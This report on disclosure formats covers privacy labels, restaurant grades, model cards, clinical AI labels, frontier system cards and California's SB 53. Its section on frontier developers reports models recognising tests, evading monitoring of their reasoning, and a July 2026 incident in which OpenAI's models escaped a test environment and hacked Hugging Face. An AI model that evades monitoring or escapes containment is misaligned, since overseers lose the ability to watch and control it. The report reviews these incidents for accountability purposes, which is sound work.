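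*Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) compared the labels with what was inside the apps. Among the apps studied, 22.2% claimed to collect no data, but on average these apps contained 1.8 tracking libraries (ready-made code from other companies that can follow users) and contacted 2.5 tracking companies. Apps that admitted collecting data averaged 4.3 libraries and 4.2 companies. A label claiming no collection is therefore often doubtful, although apps with that label do track less on average.

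Apps that use the same code also disclosed different things. Of those with Facebook's software kit, 53.2% declared that they collected a user ID. Some of the variation is legitimate because developers can use a kit in different ways, but the researchers considered the discrepancies notable. *Lalaine* (2022) checked the labels of 5,102 iPhone apps against the data the apps handled, which is similar to testing food in a laboratory.

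In 2023, the Mozilla Foundation compared Google's labels for 40 popular apps with the apps' own privacy policies and found discrepancies for nearly 80%. Because each app's company writes both documents, this comparison can only show that they disagree. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) used the same approach for Apple's labels, with a dataset of roughly half a million apps.

Some of the errors are probably unintentional. Developers may not know what data other companies' code in their apps sends, and some labels were accurate at first but are now out of date. *Matcha* presents a tool that helps developers write accurate labels by analysing their code and asking them to confirm the results.

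Developers also have a motive to under-report the data they collect. *Honesty is the Best Policy* cites a study in which demand fell for apps that disclosed collecting sensitive data. If that holds generally, developers can keep customers by under-reporting, at least until someone checks, and they gain more from a false label when users pay more attention to labels. The paper also cites a 66-week analysis that found likely under-reporting by developers who had to add a label to update their app.

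### Why two privacy experiments disagreed

Researchers tested whether people could use privacy labels before Apple and Google adopted them. Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues ran a laboratory study with 24 participants, reported in *A "Nutrition Label" for Privacy* (2009). Participants found information faster and more accurately with the label than with ordinary privacy policies, and they enjoyed the task more.

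In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) found that simplifying a privacy notice had almost no effect. They ran an online survey about risky sexual behaviour and told respondents it would help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Before answering, respondents saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy, or a blank screen if they were in the control group. The versions followed recommended practices, such as clear titles, concrete examples and a readable font, to varying degrees.

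The simpler notices had little or no effect on what people understood, what they revealed or what rights they expected to have. The policy was deliberately alarming and said the researchers would sell the data and give it to insurance companies. University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* reports that respondents were satisfied with it anyway, as was the group that saw a blank screen.

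Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book arguing that such disclosures fail, and he expected this result. To guard against suspicion, he and Chilton circulated a draft of their paper before collecting the data. The result is credible, but it contradicts Kelley's study less directly than it seems to.

The two studies differ mainly in the task. Kelley's participants had to read the document to find facts in it, so the study measured whether people can use a label when they try. The Chicago respondents wanted to get past the notice and finish a questionnaire, so that experiment measured whether a notice changes anything when people have no particular reason to read it. Most trials of drug facts boxes resemble Kelley's.

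The documents also differed. Kelley's label replaced prose with a standard layout in which each fact has a fixed place, while Ben-Shahar and Chilton tidied up a prose notice. Partial standardization may not be enough to make a policy understandable. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies* (2009), McDonald, Reeder and colleagues tested three formats on 749 internet users: ordinary prose, prose with a short standardized summary, and a standardized bulleted report. Participants could not reliably understand companies' practices from any of them.

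Respondents in the Chicago experiment also saw only one notice, so they could not compare it with others or choose a better survey. A label in an app store may matter more, because users can easily choose a rival app instead.

Inattention is probably not the whole explanation. The Chicago article describes another experiment, in which Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 people either vague or explicit privacy policies from Facebook and Google. The participants seemed to read closely, but the wording did not affect whether they thought they had consented. They apparently assumed a large company was entitled to do what it was doing.

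Clearer wording can help when people have something to gain from reading. Spurlino (2025), an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, paid participants according to their decisions and found that short, focused privacy disclosures significantly improved those decisions. Together, the experiments suggest that a good format helps people who already want the information but does little to make others want it.

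### Restaurant grades, where an inspector measures

Inspectors, rather than the restaurants themselves, determine restaurant hygiene grades. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a grade card based on a county inspector's score, with an A for 90 or more out of 100. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hygiene scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. The study became standard evidence for simple disclosure.

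The illness result has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with better data. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced the cards, so illness would have fallen afterwards even without them. The researchers found the same apparent effect when they applied the method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

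The rise in hygiene scores could also mean either cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Ho had raised the problem of leniency in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant got an A, so the grade could hardly help anyone choose. In New York, a restaurant's score on one visit poorly predicted its score on the next. The city also shifted inspectors' time from more hazardous kitchens to resolving disputes over grades.

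Even when an independent inspector fills in the summary, a company can still influence the result by putting pressure on the inspector. Posted restaurant grades create pressure that private reports do not. A restaurant can lose customers over a few points, so its owner will argue over each one, and an inspector can avoid the argument by rounding up. Kitchens also change from day to day, so a grade can go out of date.

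### What kept some forms accurate

The forms that stayed most accurate require information an outsider can check by testing the product, such as the amount of salt in a food. Deciding whether a chemical causes cancer involves interpreting many studies, and a supplier can defend a weak warning by interpreting them differently. Regulators can make such entries more reliable by making the judgement once for everyone, as the EU does when it sets a substance's classification. Suppliers then only have to copy it, and software can catch those who don't.

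The ability to check a label helps only if someone uses it. Researchers can analyse thousands of apps and compare the results with the apps' labels. Apple controls what enters its store, and *Goodbye Tracking?* suggests that Apple could reduce the discrepancies with more automated analysis of code, especially of tracking software from other companies. The inaccurate labels are therefore partly a result of how little Apple checks. Chemicals have no such gatekeeper, and analysing every drum would cost far more.

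A company can also fill in a fact sheet incorrectly because it lacks the right information. An app developer depends on the makers of the code it borrows, and a firm that mixes solvents depends on its suppliers' sheets. An error at the start of the supply chain can pass into every later form, even if everyone is honest. Penalizing the last company in the chain will not fix this unless that company can demand correct information from the others.

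The investment scenarios failed for a different reason. The prescribed formula was wrong, so stricter enforcement would only have produced more misleading figures. A prescribed formula stops companies from choosing flattering methods, but any error in it affects every product. Regulators could have discovered the problem by applying the formula to old data. For a share fund in 2007, after several good years, it would have produced optimistic projections just before the crash of 2008. That test needs no new information from companies, and regulators can run it before a form becomes compulsory.

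## What are model cards, and what do they say in practice?

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a trained AI model, including its purpose, test results and limits. It is more like a safety data sheet than a nutrition label, because the headings are fixed but the developer decides how to measure what goes under them. In 2024, about 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, had a card. Only about 2% of those cards gave specific information on risks.

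### Nine headings and a smile detector

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They were responding to models whose faults were found only after release. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Average accuracy can hide such errors. If darker-skinned women make up 5% of the test photos and the system fails on a third of them, those failures lower its overall accuracy by less than 2 percentage points.

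Mitchell and colleagues mainly proposed that developers break down their results by group, and by combinations of groups, such as older women. They also wanted separate results for conditions that might matter, such as the lighting or the type of camera. They noted that the FDA had required drug trial results by age, race and gender since 1998.

A card should be one or two pages long and have nine sections. The table shows what the researchers wrote in each section for an example model that detects smiles in photographs.

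| Section | What it covers | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | The developer, date, version and type | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018; a neural network |
| Intended use | Purposes and users, and uses to avoid | Adding cartoon smiles to photos or describing photos to blind people; not for detecting emotions |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect results | Gender and age; race, skin type, camera and lighting are relevant but untested |
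| Metrics | Measures of performance | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | The test data | Part of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The data the model learned from | Another part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination | Charts of the error rates by gender and age |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data and possible harms | The photos show public figures, and the model infers nothing new about them |
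| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns | No data on race or skin type; only two gender categories |

Each of the four error rates has a different denominator. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it misses. The false discovery rate is the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of "not smiling" labels that are wrong. The card's explanation of the last two reads more like a description of the first two, so a reader without statistical training would probably struggle with it.

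All four rates were between 4% and 14% overall, but the false discovery rate, the share of people labelled as smiling who were not, was much higher for older men than for other groups. Men as a whole also had a higher false negative rate. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might not suit a diverse audience and might be most useful for tasks such as finding fun moments in a photo collection.

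The gap for older men could arise because the model reads their faces less accurately or because fewer of them are smiling in the test photos. Suppose a model wrongly labels 10% of unsmiling faces as smiling and misses 10% of smiling ones, whatever the group. If 50 of 100 people in one group are smiling, it correctly labels 45 of them and adds 5 wrong labels, so the false discovery rate is 10%. If only 20 of 100 are smiling in another group, it correctly labels 18 of them and adds 8 wrong labels, so the rate is 31%. Developers who report false discovery rates on different photo collections may therefore publish figures that are not comparable.

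The second example was a model from Perspective API, a service that scores how toxic an online comment is. The researchers tested its first and fifth versions on the same template sentences, swapping in different words for groups of people, and scored how well each version separated toxic comments from harmless ones. The first version did poorly on several terms, especially "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual", while the fifth was more even across terms. This comparison is sound because both versions were given the same test, but the card for another company's detector would probably report a different one.

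Mitchell and colleagues wanted a format that would suit any model, so they let developers choose the measures and explain their choice. They did not prescribe tests or units, or ask for a reference value such as a person's error rate on the same photos. They accepted that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and thought it unlikely that cards could soon be standardized enough to prevent misleading results, so they also recommended third-party audits.

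### Similar proposals for data and services

Other researchers proposed related documents at about the same time. Datasheets for datasets cover the data that developers use to train and test models, and take their name from the datasheets that come with electronic components. Dataset nutrition labels also describe data, in a format inspired by food packaging. IBM's FactSheets describe a whole AI service and borrow from the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard. This was harder to do for AI, which had few agreed standards.

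Some of the people behind these formats later worked together on the CLeAR framework. In it, Chmielinski and colleagues argue that documentation should be mandatory for anyone who creates, uses or sells an AI system, and that developers should write it while they build the system, because documents written afterwards tend to be less accurate. The system cards that frontier AI developers publish grew out of the same movement, but they are far longer than two pages.

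### What developers leave blank

For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues searched 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face for keywords to see which sections each card had. In October 2022, about 43% of the site's 74,970 models had a card, and these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
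| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The training section mostly helps other developers, who can use the settings and data it lists to build a similar model. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs the limitations and evaluation sections, which most developers left out. Liang and colleagues found performance figures in only 26.9% of cards with an evaluation section, which is about 4% of all cards, although their method may have missed some. The figures also tended to cover the whole test set, without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues considered essential.

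Popular models had longer cards, but some of the extra text consisted of disclaimers, which may protect the developer without telling the reader what is likely to go wrong. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not intended for production, compared with 11.6% across all cards.

Software generated about 85% of the environmental impact sections. Two tools that build models automatically also added a standard passage on carbon emissions to the card. Developers seem to report a figure more readily when a tool produces it, but tools can produce figures for energy use much more easily than for the ways a model might cause harm.

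In Hugging Face's user study, people who write model cards found the sections on uses and limitations the hardest, which may be one reason for the gaps. But a card can take little time to write. A member of Hugging Face's research team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short cards or none, and each took about 40 minutes. At that rate, one person could write cards for all 42,859 models without one in about 14 working years, which is little for a whole industry. However, 40 minutes is probably only enough to gather existing information, not to run new tests.

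### Did better cards lead to more downloads?

The researchers used those 42 cards to test whether documentation affects use. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after they added the cards, and did the same for 92 similar models that they left alone. The change in the first group minus the change in the second is an estimate of the cards' effect.

They added the cards in two batches, a week apart. In the second batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the comparison group did not change significantly. In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group.

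Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because the three weeks after the second batch also seem to have included the holiday, and any general lull in downloads should have affected the comparison models too. The larger batch showed no effect, so the evidence that cards increase downloads is weak. The abstract of the journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), does not mention the experiment.

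Even a clear rise in downloads would have been ambiguous, because people may choose a model whose card explains how to install it without reading about its limits. A card that accurately describes a flawed model should reduce downloads.

### Risks in the cards and harms in the news

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) covers only risks, but draws on far more cards. By July 2024, Hugging Face had 461,181 cards, of which 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks. About 85% of these sections had no real content. Most of those were the site's unfilled template, and others only referred readers to another card. That left 9,668 cards with substantive information, but many were copies of one another, and only 2,672 had distinct risk text.

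*Responsible AI in the OSS*, a study of 456,545 ready-to-use models by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, found almost the same figure. It reports that 15.9% of the models had a documented evaluation and 2.2% had documented risks. The researchers removed placeholder text such as "More information needed" before counting, which they say made their rate much lower than the one Liang and colleagues had reported. The 17.4% for limitations in the table above is therefore probably too high. Many developers fill in a heading without giving any facts, and a simple check for completeness would miss this.

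Chakraborti and colleagues then examined a smaller group of open-source models with public training data (7,902 according to the abstract, 7,092 in the tables). After allowing for differences such as team size and popularity, the odds that a developer had documented risks were about 2.5 times as high if the card also included an evaluation. In this group, that means roughly 14 models in 100 with documented risks instead of 6. Careful developers may do both, so the result does not show that testing a model leads people to disclose its risks.

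The researchers also studied 789 models on a public leaderboard, where developers compete for the highest score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Models with accuracy one standard deviation higher had roughly half the odds of documenting risk, for example 4 in 100 rather than 9 in 100. Only about 70 of the 789 models had any risk documentation, so the estimate is rough. Still, the result suggests that ranking models on one measure may draw developers' attention away from everything else, as a sugar limit can lead food companies to concentrate on sugar.

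Rao and colleagues also compared the risks in model cards with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile from news reports. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort the risks and incidents into the same seven categories. Its classifications matched human ones for 84% of 50 sampled risks from the cards.

| Category | Share of risks in model cards | Share of reported incidents |
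|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

The largest gap, which Rao and colleagues call a blind spot, is in malicious use, such as scams with faked videos. Developers mostly wrote about faults they could observe when testing a model, but a fraudster may need a model that works perfectly.

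The comparison describes the cards fairly as a whole, but the cards and the reported incidents don't cover the same mix of AI systems. Most of the models on Hugging Face process language, and the card for a small program that sorts customer reviews has no need to mention faked videos. Newspapers prefer dramatic stories, so the incidents don't reliably show how often each harm occurs. The card percentages count copied text every time it appears, which gives a few widely copied passages a lot of weight.

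The gap may matter more for severe risks. A developer can measure a model's errors on a test set, but has to imagine how someone might misuse it. If developers are asked only to list "risks", they will mostly list the kind they already know how to measure.

### What readers do with the information

Several studies of model cards' readers rely on interviews. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), one interviewee thought the cards looked "more like a summary of an academic paper" than a general guide to a model. Another said that some people read documentation only when they run into a problem, and wondered how many would read a long card beforehand. The same person suggested that people without training in machine learning may not know which questions to ask. These comments are plausible, but interviews cannot show whether readers understand a card or choose a better model because of it.

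Some experiments come closer, although they tested other kinds of information about AI. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants saw explanations of a model that discriminated by race or gender. One group saw a basic explanation, another also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw still more detail. The researchers suspected that details which look rigorous but are incomplete would make the model seem fairer, and they concluded that such details led to unjustified support for it. More information can therefore make readers' judgement worse, especially if a model card has an impressive overall score and no results by group.

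Telling people about a model's weaknesses might counter this. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes an experiment on how a model's limitations affect lay users' trust. Trust is only a partial measure of success, however, because an accurate summary of a bad model should lower it.

*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 365 people chose between AI models, and one group was told how much energy the models used. In the group without this information, 4.7% chose the small language model. The test statistics imply that about 90% of the other group did.

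This effect is very large, perhaps because energy use is a single number and most people agree that less is better. Few facts on a model card are that simple. The effect would probably also be smaller outside an experiment, as the effect of food labels was.

### Model Facts labels in hospitals

The AI model summary most like a drug facts box comes from health care. Hospitals use AI models to predict which patients will deteriorate, and the doctors and nurses who see the predictions usually had no part in building the models. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* describes a model that predicts, when an adult is admitted, whether the patient will die in hospital. Its developers summarized the main facts about the model on one page, and they believed this was the first formal effort of its kind in health care.

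The page includes a warning not to use the model to decide who gets priority for intensive care. An earlier model for patients with pneumonia shows why. It predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the hospital's records, but only because doctors sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment protected them. A hospital that used the predictions to allocate beds could have sent them to an ordinary ward, without the care that was keeping them alive. The predictions would have looked accurate in a test on past records, so a reader could learn of the danger only from a written warning.

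Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) at Duke University developed the idea into a "Model Facts" label in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*. The one-page label states when clinicians should and should not use a model's output. It includes a summary, an explanation of how the model calculates its score, validation and performance results, directions for use, and warnings. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, Duke produces these labels for its own machine learning projects.

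The label looks like a drug facts box but presents different evidence. A drug facts box compares what happened to patients with and without the drug. Performance figures for a model usually show how often its predictions were right, and a correct prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it in time. A closer equivalent would have two columns comparing outcomes for patients whose doctors did and did not have the tool, and hospitals would need trials to fill them in.

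A newer proposal, *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology*, has a section on clinical evidence. Developers would have to state whether the product has been clinically tested and what research supports it, and say so explicitly if there is none. This makes missing evidence visible, as an empty cell does in a drug facts box. But the fields are open questions, such as what the study's methods and performance metrics were, so two developers could answer them fully without giving any comparable numbers.

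Clinicians also need to see the information at the right time. In interviews for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, participants preferred to have it inside the software and always available. This preference fits the results for medicines, where people soon forgot the figures. Participants also wanted familiar statistical terms, such as false positives, instead of developers' jargon.

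### The rise and repeal of the US requirement

The US came close to making such labels standard. In late 2023, the health department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalized a rule on electronic health record software. The rule required developers to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, describing how they built, validated and maintained it, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework* gives the compliance date as 31 December 2024.

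The rule applied only to software that ONC certifies, and certification is voluntary. In practice, a developer that wanted to sell records software to hospitals had little choice but to have it certified. The National Law Review reported that more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, and Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, ties some payments to using them.

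In December 2025, a year after the compliance date, ONC proposed removing the requirement, which it called the AI "model card". Its reasons, according to the law firm Reed Smith, were a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason resembles the FDA's argument against requiring drug facts boxes, that they would not broadly improve decisions. It is reasonable to ask for evidence that a rule that costs developers money benefits patients. But one year was very little time to produce that evidence, and its absence doesn't show that the cards don't help.

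Some of the intended readers wanted to keep the cards. ONC received more than 6,400 comments on its wider proposal, and TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked it to leave the model card requirement as it was. The association represents buyers of the software, so its support suggests that at least some hospitals found the information useful or expected to. The California Attorney General (2026) also wrote to ONC about the proposal and compared the required card to a nutrition label.

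ONC published its final rule on 28 October 2026. It kept 20 of the 34 certification criteria it had proposed to remove, but dropped all the source attributes and a requirement to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, so the requirement will have lasted just under two years.

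Developers still have some duties, and the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises them to check their obligations under customer contracts, FDA requirements and anti-discrimination laws. A large hospital system could require the same 31 items in its contracts, but a small practice probably has too little bargaining power and will have to rely on whatever the developer chooses to disclose.

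## How do frontier AI developers report their risk findings today?

Frontier AI developers report their risk findings in long documents that each company designs for itself. OpenAI and Anthropic put a summary at the front, but the two summaries cover different tests and use different scales. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. The law lists the topics but lets each company choose its own measures and units.

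### The documents a reader meets

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model. It reports tests for dangerous abilities and for more ordinary problems, such as wrong answers to medical questions. The card is hard to follow without the company's safety framework, a standing policy that defines capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability) and the safeguards the company promises at each one. The card's main findings are usually about which of these thresholds the model has reached.

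Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Around the time of a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such a policy, and four more joined later. Only 12 had done so when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted them for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

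Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low" and refers readers to the company's August risk report for the full argument. METR has published a similar report covering several companies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI, as having given METR access to their most capable internal models for that report.

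Some companies now have two frameworks. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. TensorFeed, an AI news site, reports that OpenAI published a similar Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Anyone checking whether a company kept a promise therefore has to work out which document contains it.

Customers also have little time to read all this. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists seven models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released between 9 and 18 November.

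### What the summaries contain

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 opens with an executive summary that covers biological and chemical weapons, the model's ability to do AI research, cyberattacks, harmful requests and the model's behaviour when it works on a computer by itself. The company says the model has "CB-1" but not "CB-2" capabilities, and briefly explains that CB-1 concerns known weapons and CB-2 concerns novel ones.

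The summary includes unfavourable results, so it is more than advertising. In one set of tests, run without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated. A reader who knows the field can learn a lot from the summary's few paragraphs.

Its reference values are less helpful. Anthropic mostly compares Opus 5.5 with its own earlier models, so readers learn that it "differed only modestly" from Claude Mythos 5.1 on biological and chemical risks. That is useful to someone who already understands how dangerous Mythos 5.1 is, but it doesn't help a customer choose between Claude and a rival. Small differences between successive models could also add up to a large change that no single summary describes.

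OpenAI published a short safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, as a separate web page with numbered points, and included the same overview in the full system card. According to the overview, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks. This is a relative figure, like "half the risk of stroke" in a drug advertisement, so it doesn't show how often either model was flagged.

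OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also starts with highlights, which the blogger thezvi goes through in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI acknowledges that the new Astra shows more signs of recognizing when it is being tested and is better in some tests at evading monitoring of its reasoning. Under its thresholds, the company classifies both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, and Astra also as "High" for AI self-improvement.

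These grades are interpretive labels, like the letters of Nutri-Score. They are quick to read, but OpenAI wrote the scale, ran most of the tests and awarded the grades. A public authority is responsible for the Nutri-Score formula, and a shopper can check a grade against the nutrients on the pack.

Neither company's summary seems to be written for the general public, since readers need to understand terms such as "jailbreak" (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) and "monitorability". Both summaries are closer to the abstract of a scientific paper than to a drug facts box. Much of the full text has another purpose. thezvi remarks that many things have to be in a system card in case something goes wrong, even though they look exactly as one would expect.

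Outsiders have summarized system cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns them into trading cards so that people can compare models, assess the safety evidence and find gaps in the reporting. Schwartz and Woloshin similarly made drug facts boxes from FDA reviews, but those reviews drew on data that companies had to submit to the agency, while anyone summarizing system cards has to rely on what the developers chose to publish.

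### Short cards and late cards

The cards vary widely in length. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from April 2025, had six pages. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, published a month later, had 120. OpenAI now publishes its cards as linked web pages with a PDF version, so page counts are now a less useful measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October, has more than 20 headings on general safety alone in its contents list, including hallucinations, mental health and whether the model obeys restrictions.

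Some developers have also published cards describing a model's risks only after customers had started using it. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model to the public, and xAI published a card for Grok 4 in August 2025, about six weeks after the model's release.

A longer card isn't necessarily better, since a developer can add pages without running a harder test. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broader assessment of the companies. The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the grades for three of the six areas they assessed.

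| Developer | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D |

The three leading companies got the same grade for assessing risk and differed more in their frameworks. The reviewers credited Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models. They also credited Meta with a more detailed framework, but wanted it to add a way to audit compliance. For xAI, they found no data on whether its models can do AI research, and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

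The experts used their own judgement to weigh the evidence, so the difference between a C and a C+ may not mean much. The gap between the first three companies and the last two is probably real, because it appears in every column.

### What California requires developers to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It concerns catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

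Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. The report gives basic facts, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add "summaries of all of the following", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in a database of AI laws:

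- "Assessments of catastrophic risks from the frontier model" under the company's own framework
- "The results of those assessments"
- "The extent to which third-party evaluators were involved"
- "Other steps taken to fulfill the requirements of the frontier AI framework"

The list sets no measure, unit, reference value or maximum length. For example, a developer must summarize the results of its biological weapons tests, but the law does not specify which tests to run, how hard to try to bring out the model's abilities, or whether to compare the score with an expert's. The definition of catastrophic risk includes numbers, but developers don't have to estimate the probability of such an event. Two companies could therefore comply fully without giving readers any figures to compare.

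SB 53 made reporting mandatory but deliberately standardized only the headings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". However, the legislature's findings at the start of the law call for "Mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers".

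Developers had reason to prefer this. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised it for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". Flexibility also makes sense because tests of AI models go out of date quickly. A score that the law required in 2025 might have been useless by 2026, and the legislature would have had to amend the law to change it. A regulator can update a technical form more easily, as the FDA does when it revises serving sizes, but SB 53 does not give any agency the power to write such a form.

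A developer doesn't have to write a separate summary either. It complies if the required information is in a larger document, "including a system card or model card". This avoids duplication, but the public may have to search through a long card for four short answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have summaries that save readers much of this searching, though the law does not require a summary at the front.

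SB 53 also has rules for what happens when a developer publishes too little or gets something wrong:

| Provision | What the law allows or requires |
|---|---|
| Redactions | Developers may remove text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| Explanation of redactions | Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years |
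| False statements | Developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk |
| Exception | The ban does not cover a statement "made in good faith" that was "reasonable under the circumstances" |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation |

The rule on redactions lets readers see that a developer has removed text, but it doesn't alert them to tests the developer never ran.

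The good-faith exception is reasonable because the science is new and honest testers can be wrong. It is also generous, since a developer may sincerely believe that a weak test was adequate. When the rules don't define an adequate test, the state will struggle to prove that this belief was unreasonable.

### Risk summaries that the public never sees

Developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and this use carries its own risks. Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to the office.

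These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish their risk assessments of internal models, but the legislature removed that requirement to address the opposition's concerns. It also removed a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

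The public reporting duty starts only when a developer makes a model available to someone else for use. An internal test doesn't trigger it, whatever the result. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and nobody would have learned about it from a report due at release. SB 53 separately requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but most categories of incident require death, injury or another catastrophic outcome.

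Secrecy has some justification, because a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could help someone else's model do the same. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that developers publish redacted versions of the quarterly reports. This would take little extra work, since the reports already exist. The paper acknowledges that outsiders would find the contents hard to verify without access to the models.

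### Rules in Europe, New York and Illinois

In the EU, developers report mainly to regulators. The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives developers one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused but still has to comply with the Act by other means.

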